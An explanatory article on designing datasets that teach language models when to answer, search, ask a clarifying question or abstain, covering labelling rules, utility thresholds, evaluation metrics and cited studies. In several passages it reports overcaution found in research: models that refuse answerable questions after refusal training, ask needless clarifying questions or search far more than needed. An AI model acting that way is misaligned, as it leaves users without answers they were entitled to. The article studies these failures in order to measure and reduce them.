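# Datasets for teaching language models when to answer, retrieve, clarify or abstain: labelling, negative and ambiguous examples, and test leakage

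## The four actions and what a labelled example contains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, one fragment at a time. When given a question, it usually continues with an answer, even if it lacks the information it needs. Sometimes it should instead look up the information first, ask the user which of two things they meant, or say that it can't answer. Developers try to teach models to choose among these four actions with labelled examples. Each example pairs a situation with the action that suits it, and training on many of them makes the model more likely to choose the suitable action in similar situations.

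Four actions cover most of what a model can do with a question. To *answer* is to reply using information already in the model or its context (all the text it receives along with the question). To *retrieve* is to search documents or call a tool (a program the model can run, such as a database lookup) for missing information before replying. To *clarify* is to ask for information that only the user can supply. To *abstain* is to decline to answer because no available action would make an answer reliable. Refusing a dangerous request is different from abstaining, because the model may be able to answer reliably.

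The collective name for such moves, *epistemic actions*, comes from research on human problem solving. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into rows. A player might push a piece to the left of the screen and then bring it back to where it was. Kirsh and Maglio argued that moves like this help the player think. They defined an epistemic action as a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition, by saving memory, saving mental steps or making an error less likely. A *pragmatic* action, by contrast, brings someone closer to a physical goal. Examples of epistemic actions include leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder and scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite.

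Writers on AI have mostly kept that contrast. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a car that checks its blind spot before it changes lanes. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) counts searching and asking a clarifying question as epistemic actions and treats answering as the commitment that follows. Its formula for choosing among actions treats committing at once as the "null action", with a cost of zero. A dataset needs a wider definition of "epistemic action" that covers any move chosen for its effect on what the model knows or claims. Retrieving and clarifying change what it knows, while answering and abstaining settle what it claims. All four must be in the same set because they compete, so an example that teaches a model to clarify also teaches it that answering would have been a mistake.

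Published datasets define the four actions differently, and they differ most over abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for models that act through tools, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) both count a request for clarification as a kind of abstention. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), the training target for an unanswerable question has the model decline, then ask for the missing information or name it. Treating clarification as abstention gives a bare refusal and a well-aimed question the same label. That is reasonable if the only concern is false answers, but the difference may matter a good deal to a user who could have supplied the missing information in one word. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) separates the two for that reason. The model should ask if the user can supply the missing fact, and decline if no reply from the user would help. Anyone who pools data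 from several of these sources has to relabel some of it first.

### One question under four labels

Suppose an employee types "How much parental leave do I get?" into her company's assistant. The company's handbook gives employees 24 weeks of leave in Portugal and 18 in Canada.

In the first version, the handbook page is in the context and the employee has mentioned that she works in Lisbon. The model has all the information it needs, so it should answer "24 weeks".

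Now keep Lisbon but take the page away, and give the model a search tool that reaches the handbook. It should retrieve.

If the page is put back and Lisbon is removed, it lists two figures, and nothing in the conversation or the records the model can access shows which one applies. The model should clarify by asking which country she works in.

In the last version, the employee works at a new office in Chile. The handbook predates that office, and no other source the model can open covers it. Asking her would not help, because the policy is what she wants to know. The model should abstain, and ideally say in a sentence what it could not find and refer her to the personnel department.

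The same seven words have received four different labels, so the label depends on the whole situation, and small changes to the situation can change it. If a tool could open the employee's personnel record, the model could look up her country instead of asking her, and the clarify case would become a retrieve case. If the company gave 24 weeks everywhere, the model could answer without knowing her country. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases its benchmark on this last point, that a missing fact may not affect the answer. Its agents plan operations for a person who knows facts that appear in neither the request nor the records, and only some of those facts would change the plan. An optimisation program computes which ones, so the value of a question does not depend on an annotator's opinion.

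Baidya describes a case closely related to the clarify case. A user asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the correct clause, which requires two years of continuous service, and says yes, but the user has worked there for only fourteen months. The mistake was choosing to answer. Tests of the search and of whether the reply matched its source would both miss this mistake, because the assistant found the right document and its reply was faithful to the text.

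### The fields of a record

A record is the written form of one such situation together with its label. For the clarify version of the parental-leave question it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How much parental leave do I get? |
| Conversation | None; this is the first message |
| Documents | Handbook page: 24 weeks in Portugal, 18 in Canada |
| Available tools | Handbook search; no access to personnel records |
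| Action label | Clarify |
| Reason for the label | The figure depends on the country, which only the employee can supply |
| Reference response | "Do you work in Portugal or in Canada?" |
| Seed identifier | leave-001 |
| Model and date | Model A, version 2; 1 October 2026 |

The first four fields describe the situation and go into the prompt, the text that the model reads. The model should learn to produce the action label and the reference response. The remaining fields are for the people who build and check the dataset, and the reason especially has to stay out of the prompt. Baidya's records contain a list of missing facts, which his rules leave empty for every answer example. A model that saw the list could tell which examples to answer without looking at the question.

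An action label is useful even when the reference response already shows the action, because it helps distinguish a wrong choice of action from a right choice carried out badly. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, built a calendar assistant that decided whether to ask or act in one step and wrote its question in another. When a request was missing one detail, the assistant succeeded in 75% of runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the main failures, it correctly decided to ask but then asked for a detail it already had, such as the start time when only the duration was missing. Restricting the question-writing step to the missing details raised success to 100% without changing the decision rule.

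The Chile example needs the tools field because the right label depends on what the model can access. The seed identifier identifies the *seed item*, the original question, passage or conversation from which several examples were made. All four versions of the parental-leave question have the same seed identifier, so a developer can keep them together when splitting the data.

The example includes the model's name because models know different things. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both should find out which film the user means, while a model that knows only one has no second reading to ask about. The example also includes the date because handbooks change, and a correct answer of "24 weeks"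 can become wrong next January.

Baidya's format is similar to the one above, with fields for the query, the documents, the action and the response, plus lists of known and missing facts and notes on source and difficulty. It has no fields for tools, model or date. His design mostly works without them because his system searches before every decision and may answer only from what the search returned. The missing fields matter once a dataset lets a model answer from memory or choose whether to search.

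### Training, testing and retrieval

A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, a very large collection of numbers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, called the *training set*. A program adjusts the parameters so that the target response to each prompt becomes more probable. Developers use a second set of examples, the *validation set*, to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop training or which version to keep. They keep a third set, the *held-out test*, out of training and use it to estimate performance on new cases. The test only serves this purpose if they don't use it until the end, because choosing the version with the best test score turns the test into another validation set.

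*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) changes the prompt but not the model's parameters. Before the model replies, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the context. In the standard arrangement, this search runs for every question, so the model never decides whether to retrieve anything. The retrieve label is meant to teach it to make that decision.

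### Macro F1

Suppose a model has chosen an action for each of 100 test questions. A *confusion matrix* sets its choices against the labels. In this invented one, each row is a correct label and each column is what the model did:

| Correct label | Answered | Retrieved | Clarified | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 54 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Retrieve | 6 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Clarify | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
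| Abstain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 100 |

The model made the right choice in 73 of 100 cases (the diagonal), so its accuracy is 0.73. That is only 0.13 higher than the 0.60 a model would get by answering every time.

Macro F1 is harder to score well on. It is calculated from the precision and recall for each action. *Precision* is the share of the model's uses of an action that were correct. *Recall* is the share of the questions requiring an action on which the model took it. For answer, precision is 54/70, or 0.77, and recall is 54/60, or 0.90. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Answer gets 0.83, retrieve 0.65, and clarify and abstain 0.40 each. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the four, 0.57, so the 8 abstain questions count as much as the 60 answer questions. The model that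 always answers would score 0.75 on answer and zero on the other actions, for a macro F1 of 0.19.

Clarify and abstain both score 0.40 for different reasons. The model abstained only twice, correctly both times, but missed six other cases where it should have abstained. It asked for clarification eight times, and half of those questions needed a different action. A developer would fix these problems differently, and the average score doesn't distinguish them, so the confusion matrix is worth printing beside it.

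There are other reasons to print the confusion matrix. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 52.4 (out of 100) for one fine-tuned model on a test where a direct answer is never correct. The direct-answer class therefore scores zero but still makes up a quarter of the average. Over the other three classes, the same matrix gives a macro F1 of 69.9. Macro F1 also changes with the mix of labels in the test, because precision depends on that mix. Baidya's main result is that fine-tuning raised the score by 20.3 points, from 35.3 to 55.6. But the lower figure comes from 900 examples with equal numbers of each action and the higher one from a set of 5,218, so some of the gain may be due to the change of test. He also gives his baseline's recall as 12% for asking and 9% for abstaining in one place, and as 2% and 26% in another.

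### Earlier datasets

Most older datasets cover one or two of the actions. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) mixes reading-comprehension questions that a passage answers with others that it doesn't, so it covers answer and abstain. AmbigQA (2020) collects questions with more than one reading. Developers still use the answer-or-abstain design. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, they had an LLM review each training question and either keep its reference answer or replace it with "I don't know". Later datasets cover more actions. *InteractComp* (2025) lets a model answer, search the web or ask the user yes-or-no questions. Baidya's dataset has answer, ask and abstain. Ross and colleagues name four kinds of response, but direct answering is never the correct one in their dataset. None of these three datasets includes all four actions as possible correct labels.

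Baidya assembled his examples by converting the labels of four older datasets, a process that can easily change what an action means. ShARC (2018), in which users ask about government rules, suits the ask label because its system asks users follow-up questions. Baidya also turns the "follow-up" flag in QuAC (2018), a set of conversations about Wikipedia passages, into the ask label. But in QuAC the person answering uses that flag to suggest that the person asking should ask more about the topic. Examples converted in this way teach a model to ask the user for help at points where the original speaker answered the question.

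## Deciding which action is correct

Two annotators who label the same question should reach the same label, so they need a rule. The rule behind the parental-leave examples is a series of checks:

1. List the facts that a reliable answer needs.
2. Cross off every fact the model already has, in its context or from training. If none are left, the label is answer.
3. See whether an available tool could supply the rest. If so, the label is retrieve.
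4. See whether the user could supply it. If so, the label is clarify.
5. If neither could, the label is abstain.

A fact belongs on the list only if a different value would change the answer, so if everyone gets 24 weeks, the employee's country doesn't belong on it.

Using a tool comes before asking the user because a search usually takes a second or two, while a question interrupts someone and means waiting for a reply. This order is a judgement, and it doesn't always hold. For example, opening an employee's personnel record to find her country may be more intrusive than asking her.

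### Recoverable and irrecoverable information

Baidya bases his three labels on a similar list. He divides the facts a question needs into known and missing, and calls a missing fact *recoverable* if the user could plausibly supply it. The model should answer if nothing is missing and the documents support a complete answer, ask for the missing fact if it is recoverable, and otherwise abstain.

This definition doesn't include retrieve. Baidya's system always searches first, so only the user can supply whatever is still missing. One of his abstain examples is "What is the GDP of Iceland?" His collection of facts included Iceland's location and nickname but nothing about its economy. Abstain is the right label for a system limited to that collection, but not for a model with web search, which could easily look up the figure. Checks 3 and 4 correct the definition by making the label depend on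 who or what could supply the missing fact.

Annotators must also avoid treating the answer itself as something the user could supply. In one of Baidya's training examples, a user asks "How did the album sell?" The record lists "sales performance" as the missing fact, and the target response is "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?" But the user asked because they don't know how the album sold. One of his systems has a similar problem because it asks the user whenever the retrieved passages disagree strongly. If two handbook pages conflict, an employee can say which country she works in, but she probably doesn't know which page is out of date.

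Baidya also gives each question an incompleteness score, the number of missing facts divided by the total number of known and missing facts. His formula assigns "abstain" to any question that scores close to 1, even if the user could supply every missing fact. This rule fails on "Schedule a meeting", a test request from Sun. The request gives none of the date, start time, duration and list of attendees that a calendar entry needs, so it scores 1 on those four fields. Sun's assistant, running on a small IBM model called Granite, asked for the details and succeeded in all ten runs.

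### What each action is worth

A search may return the wrong page, and a user may misread a clarifying question, but the checks treat a fact as either available or not. *Expected utility* accounts for these errors by giving each outcome a value and weighting it by its probability. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0. Suppose also that a search subtracts 0.1 and a question to the user subtracts 0.2, and that the model answers after either one.

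| Action | Chance of a correct answer | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 | −0.6 |
| Retrieve | 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Clarify | 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Abstain | None | 0 | 0 |

Clarify has the highest score. If the penalty for asking a question rises to 0.4, for example because the user is driving, the score for clarify falls to 0.4 and retrieve becomes the better choice. The two score equally when the penalty is 0.3.

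The correct label also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, even when the question, documents and model stay the same. With the question back at 0.2, retrieve is best if the penalty is below 1, clarify is best between 1 and 15, and abstain is best above 15.

The choice between answering and abstaining reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct and *c* the penalty for an error. Answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) and abstaining is worth 0, so answering is better when

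*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. If there is no penalty for errors, the model should always guess. The threshold rises when the model has a better alternative than abstaining. If the best alternative is worth *v*, the model should answer only when *p* > (*c* + *v*) / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the option of asking a question worth 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9.

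The five checks give the same labels as this calculation under three conditions. Each source must be certain either to supply the missing fact or not to, a wrong answer must be worth less than abstaining, and the penalty for asking a question must be larger than the penalty for searching but smaller than the value of a correct answer. Answering is then worth 1 when the model has every fact, retrieving is worth slightly less, and clarifying is worth slightly less than retrieving. Many everyday questions come close enough to these conditions for the checks to be sufficient. For the others, the label is undefined until someone specifies the penalties. Baidya describes his utilities only in words, such as a "moderate cost" for asking, so nobody could calculate a label from them.

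If the developers don't specify how good or bad each outcome is, the model follows its own habits. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 27B, a model from Google, could abstain but wasn't told how sure it should be before answering. It tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. If that confidence matched its accuracy, the formula implies a penalty of about 0.63. A penalty that low treats a wrong answer as doing less harm than a right one does good, which few developers of a medical or legal assistant would choose.

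*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target in the prompt. The best policy at every target is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the target and otherwise to say "I don't know". Models don't follow such instructions exactly. In one experiment with explicit thresholds, Gemma underweighted its own confidence, so a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

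A dataset can set its penalties once for all examples or separately in each record. Setting them once is simpler, but the trained model will then have the same risk tolerance everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises methods that use fixed rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions for this reason. It also cites an earlier attempt to train on targets stated in the prompt, which failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets. Penalties that vary between records have to appear in the prompt. Otherwise the model is trained on identical prompts with different labels and cannot learn what separates them.

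### When a question is worth asking

An input can have several readings without needing clarification. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example "She's from Boston", which could mean Boston, Georgia, but typically doesn't. They argue that the case for asking depends on how much the user's reply would improve the model's answer. Asking helps little if one reading is much more likely than the others, or if the model wouldn't know the answer even after the user had chosen a reading.

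An experiment with GPT-3, now a very old model, tested how dominant readings affect the benefit of clarification on questions from AmbigQA. When every reading had equal weight, a clarifying exchange raised the share of correct answers from 22.7% to 40.8%. When readings were sampled to approximate what people usually mean, the share rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain was smaller because the model's first guess was more often the intended reading.

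Sometimes a clarifying question is unnecessary even if the readings are equally likely, because the same response suits all of them. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an exact test. If at least one action is acceptable under every possible reading, the model should take it. If every reading has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask. If the request has no solution at all, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the request's requirements, which they call relaxing.

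One of their examples has four residents choosing an apartment. The rule is to pick the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is best. These are the full rankings, where 1 is a resident's favourite:

| Apartment | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

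Apartment 1 wins when all the preferences are known. If the model isn't told whether Resident 1 prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1, it should still choose apartment 1 without asking. Swapping the two would move apartment 1 up to second place on that resident's list, but its worst ranking would still be 3. If the hidden preference is between apartments 1 and 2, the model has to ask, because swapping them would give apartment 1 a worst ranking of 4 and apartment 2 a worst ranking of 3, so apartment 2 would win. Both versions leave out one comparison by the same resident, so a model that asks whenever something is missing will get only the second version right.

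Li and colleagues built 4,320 such tasks, in pairs like the one above, about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. Half of the tasks needed no question or change of requirements. A program calculated the correct label for every task. They tested four models on the tasks and counted GPT-OSS-120B's unfinished replies as failures.

| Model | Correct decision | Both decisions in a pair correct | Correct decision and content |
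|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

Most of the wrong decisions by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were needless interventions. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude's 551. In one scheduling task, Claude asked about a preference even though the same time slot was acceptable either way. That slot was the single best choice under one possible preference and tied with a second slot under the other.

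This doesn't show that current models ask too many questions in ordinary conversation. The apartment prompt stated that one comparison was missing and listed asking among the model's options. Users rarely say what they have left out, so a model might ask too many questions on these tasks and still miss the gaps in an ordinary request.

The scores in the last column are low because the original instructions described the required fields inconsistently. Astra chose the relax label correctly all 720 times, but every one of those responses failed the content check because it left a required field empty. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, a precise description of the required output raised Astra's fully correct responses from 50.8% to 94.4% and its correct decisions from 92.6% to 94.6%. Also asking the model for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised correct decisions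 to 97.6%.

Annotators could borrow that last step by writing down the best reply under each reading before choosing "clarify". If one reply serves for all of them, the label is "answer". This check needs no probabilities or utility values, so it makes sense to do it before the utility calculation. It can't replace the calculation, because it would have the model ask a question even when the only reading that needs a different reply is unlikely. With the utility values used earlier, the model should answer without asking when one reading is more than 90% likely and it knows the answer under that reading.

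A question-answering dataset doesn't need a fifth label for relaxing a constraint. If no apartment meets both the rent limit and the commuting limit, and the model can determine this from the request, it can answer that nothing fits and say which limit to raise.

### Keeping the estimates with the label

Sun argues that a system should keep its *signals* (its estimates about a situation) separate from its *policy* (the rule that turns those estimates into an action). In his simplest design, one component estimates the probability that the model has enough information. Under a fixed rule, the system then acts if the estimate is above a threshold and seeks more information if it isn't. A developer can trace a failure to the estimate, the rule or the way the system carried out the action, and fix only that part.

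He tested this on 150 factual questions. The system started with three passages and could stop there or fetch more, up to nine. For 50 "medium" questions, the answer was absent from the first three passages but present by the ninth. When a single prompt both judged the passages and chose the action, the system retrieved the answer before stopping on only 12% of the medium questions according to the text, or 14% according to the results table. In 64% of the failures, the model wrote that the answer was absent but stopped anyway. With a separate estimate and a fixed threshold, the same model reached 86% or 88%, as the text and table again differ.

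Part of the improvement came from searching more often in general. On easy questions, where the first three passages already held the answer, the single prompt averaged 0.10 extra fetches and the separate estimate averaged 0.62. These extra fetches are a better measure of judgement about when to search than the score on medium questions, which Sun defined in such a way that a system that always fetched everything would score 100%. The more persuasive evidence is the model that correctly identified the answer as missing but stopped searching anyway. A label of "stop" alone would not have shown that its estimate was right and its choice of action was wrong.

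A dataset can keep the same separation by storing the estimates and costs beside each label. For the worked example, the extra fields would be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | Now 0.60; after a search 0.90; after a question 0.95 |
| Costs | Wrong answer 3; search 0.1; question 0.2 |
| Rule | Choose the highest expected utility |
| Label | Clarify |
| Nearest change | Retrieve, if a question costs more than 0.3 |

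If the developers later decide that clarifying questions annoy users more than they had thought, they can recalculate every label instead of paying annotators to start again. The last field also helps them find examples whose labels would change with a small adjustment to the penalties. The estimates, like the written reason, have to stay out of the prompt. They also apply to only one model, since another might be right 95% of the time without searching.

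### Sequences of actions

Some requests need more than one action. Suppose the employee asks about parental leave without naming her country, and the handbook page isn't in the context. The model needs to retrieve the page and may also need to ask for her country. It should search first, because the page may give the same allowance for every country, in which case it doesn't need to ask. In other cases the model has to ask first, because it can't look up tomorrow's weather, for example, until it knows the town.

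The simplest way to label a sequence is to make one record for each decision, labelled with the next action only. The first leave record contains no page and has the label retrieve. The second contains the page, with its figures for Portugal and Canada, and has the label clarify. The third contains the employee's reply, "Portugal", and has the label answer. All three share a seed identifier. Annotators can't write the whole sequence in advance because each label depends on what the previous action returns. If the search had returned a page with one allowance for everyone, the second record's label would have been answer.

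Each training record has to contain everything the earlier steps revealed. In one of Sun's tests, systems had to find a person in a database from a partial description. Checking one wrong candidate also ruled out others, which cut the possibilities from five to three. The system that kept track of this succeeded every time. Two prompted versions, which never received the shortened list, succeeded in 35% of runs, and Sun attributes their failures to that omission. A training record with the same omission would teach a model to choose an action without the information that justified it.

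The value of a first action also depends on what the model can do next. The earlier calculation assumed that the model answers whatever the search returns. Suppose instead that the 10% of failures are searches that find nothing useful, and that the model can recognise them and abstain. Retrieve is then worth 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the model can also abstain after an unhelpful reply, clarify rises to 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so retrieve is now the better first action, although no penalty has changed. If the model can ask the user after a failed search, and the question is still worth 0.75, searching first is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.875. The annotation instructions should therefore specify how many further steps the model may take.

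### Mixed replies

A model can also combine actions in one message: "You get 24 weeks in Portugal and 18 in Canada. Which country do you work in?" Macro F1 requires a single label per example, so a dataset needs a convention for such replies. A workable one is to label them by whether the user has to respond to get what they asked for.

The reply above is an answer under that convention, because the employee can read off her own figure and the question at the end is optional. In the clarify example from the parental-leave set, giving both figures is probably better than asking when the page lists two countries, because it saves her a turn. The clarify label is right if the assistant has to enter one figure on a leave form, or if the page covers forty countries. The record should state that requirement, since the label depends on it.

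A reply such as "You get 24 weeks of leave, assuming you work in Portugal" counts as an answer, but it commits the model to one reading of the question. An annotator should accept it only if the assumption is likely enough to pass the threshold for answering. "Leave depends on your country, so which one do you work in?" should be labelled "clarify" because, although it gives some information, the user still has to reply before learning how much leave they get. If a message contains two separate requests and the model can answer only one, the annotator should split the message into two records, each with its own label.

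A second field can record any additional action, so that developers can count mixed replies without giving them a separate class. Developers should also tell the model whether mixed replies are allowed. In a follow-up test by Li and colleagues, the first response had to ask a question or propose a change and leave the final action blank until the user replied. Most of Claude's failures happened before it had produced an acceptable first response, often because it had also filled in the final action. Some of those responses might have been helpful in a chat window, but the test's instructions ruled them out.

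## Labels that depend on what the model knows

The second of the five checks crosses off every fact the model already has, in its context or from training. Annotators can't see what a model learned in training, only what is in its context. Suppose the employee asks her assistant what year Portugal joined the European Community, with no documents in the context. A large model correctly answers "1986" every time, while a small model gets it right in four attempts out of ten. If both have a search tool, the label is "answer" for the large model and "retrieve" for the small one. Without the tool, the small model should abstain.

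A *model-dependent label* holds for one model because it is based on what that model can answer. When a record's documents contain the answer, its label depends much less on the model, since most current models can read a figure from a page.

### Sampling a model's answers

The usual way to find out what a model knows is to quiz it:

1. Choose a question with a trusted reference answer.
2. Ask the model the question *k* times, each time in a new conversation.
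3. Grade each reply against the reference answer.
4. Divide the number of correct replies by *k*, and label the question "answer" if the result reaches a threshold.

The threshold should reflect how bad a wrong answer is. If the model falls short of it, this quiz doesn't show whether the right label is retrieve, clarify or abstain.

The share correct is only an estimate, and with ten attempts it is a rough one. Suppose the label "answer" requires at least 8 correct replies out of 10:

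| How often the model is really right | Chance of receiving the label "answer" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

With ten attempts and an 80% requirement, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time still receives the label about 38% of the time. A question it gets right exactly 80% of the time should receive the label but misses it about 32% of the time. The error for the 70% question falls to 11% with 40 attempts and to about 2% with 100. Developers can save money by asking every question ten times and making extra attempts only on those that score near the threshold.

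Dataset builders can also leave borderline questions out of the training set. Leaving them out of the test set is worse, because they require the hardest decisions and removing them would raise the score without improving the model.

The share of correct answers also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Tang and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, sampled 16 at 0.5 and sorted questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". They counted the first two groups as questions the model should answer. The same model could pass or fail depending on the conditions, so a record should include the temperature, the prompt and the number of attempts.

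Grading also introduces errors. A program that looks for an exact match marks "the first of January 1986" wrong if the reference is "1 January 1986". In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found that comparing wording often marked correct replies wrong and incorrect replies right, so they had an LLM compare each reply with the reference. In a small manual check, the LLM's grades were right 97% of the time.

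Some developers skip the reference answers and treat agreement among the replies as a sign of knowledge. This takes less work, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten replies, causing the question to be labelled "answer".

### The first refusal datasets

Developers first used model-dependent labels to teach models to say "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (2023) split a training set into questions the model could already answer and questions it couldn't, then trained the model to refuse the second group. *R-Tuning* asked each question only once, so a question the model got right 30% of the time had a 30% chance of being labelled as known. Cheng and colleagues sampled several answers per question when they built the "Idk" datasets in 2024.

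Models trained this way began refusing questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that after such training, accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

Zhu and colleagues proposed two causes. One was that questions the model represents in nearly the same way often received opposite labels, so the model couldn't learn where the boundary between the labels lay. The other was that the model's knowledge changed during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well and retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The probability it gave the correct option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Some questions labelled "I don't know"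 had become answerable while their labels stayed the same, although not every improvement meant that the model now knew the answer, because a rise from 10% to 15% also counts.

Their method, CRaFT, does this short training run first and removes "I don't know" examples on which the model improved. From the remainder, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but it also removes questions to which the model confidently gives the same wrong answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied CRaFT to three model families and then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. Doing the safety training first substantially reduced how many factual questions the models got right.

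### When a search would help

The label "retrieve" needs a second quiz, in which the model answers the same questions after a search. The two results give four cases:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without documents** | Answer | Answer; the documents do harm |
| **Wrong without documents** | Retrieve | Clarify or abstain |

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives an example of the retrieve case. A model asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected answered 1977 without documents and 1901 with them. The paper also describes questions on which the documents changed one wrong answer to another. Those questions belong in the bottom-right cell, where annotators must still decide whether the user could supply the missing information.

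The search used to make the labels has to run as it would for a real user. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* also reports, as a comparison, searches that included the correct answer in the query. Labels made from such searches would teach the model to look for documents it couldn't find without being given the answer.

The label depends on the difference between two noisy quiz scores. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, with or without documents. With ten attempts in each condition, it will still get at least two more right with documents about 20% of the time. Under the utility values used earlier, a search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. Ten attempts are far too few to detect a gain that small. A practical rule is to label a question "retrieve" only when the difference is large, and to sample the close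 cases again or drop them.

More information can hurt, but people tend to assume it can't, so the top-right cell is easy to forget. When Zhou and colleagues gave models ten irrelevant passages, accuracy fell and refusals rose on the questions the models knew best. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports a similar effect on a model that was grading other answers. Searching made it more uncertain on 14% of questions in one dataset and 29% in another, mostly where the passages were only partly relevant or disagreed. Such questions are good candidates for the top-right cell, although more uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean a wrong verdict.

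When the model knows the answer and the retrieved documents don't help, the question can supply two useful training examples. One has no documents in the context and the label "answer", which discourages an unnecessary search. The other has the unhelpful documents in the context and the same label, which teaches the model to disregard them. Zhou and colleagues trained models on prompts with both helpful and unhelpful passages, and used a refusal as the target only if the model didn't know the answer and the passages didn't contain it. This reduced needless refusals, while R-Tuning increased them, but better refusals didn't always come with higher overall accuracy.

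### Searching too much

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how a search tool affects models' responses to unanswerable questions. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not. The unanswerable ones ask about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search.

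On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points), but lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper's figures of 24.0% and 12.8% for these changes are relative.

The average drop in abstention accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of it. That model fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The nine figures without search average 53.6%, not the 54.7% given in the table. A separate test is more persuasive because it varied only the number of searches. As the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19 searches, its abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions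 stopped improving after about seven searches.

One possible reason is that few people write pages explaining that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated a problem with the question. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents did so, and 16–20% of the time when none did. This is a correlation, since the two groups contained different questions. Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have ranked the artificial documents too low, or that ordinary ones outnumbered them.

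They also counted unnecessary searches. For each question with a correct outcome, they made the model reply after fewer and fewer searches to find the smallest number that still gave a correct outcome. On average, six models searched 0.62 times per question when 0.36 would have been enough, about 70% more than needed. Developers can use the same procedure to label a sequence of searches. They label each decision "retrieve" until the model has made the smallest sufficient number of searches, then label the next decision "answer" or "abstain". They should sample several replies at that point, because a single correct one might be luck.

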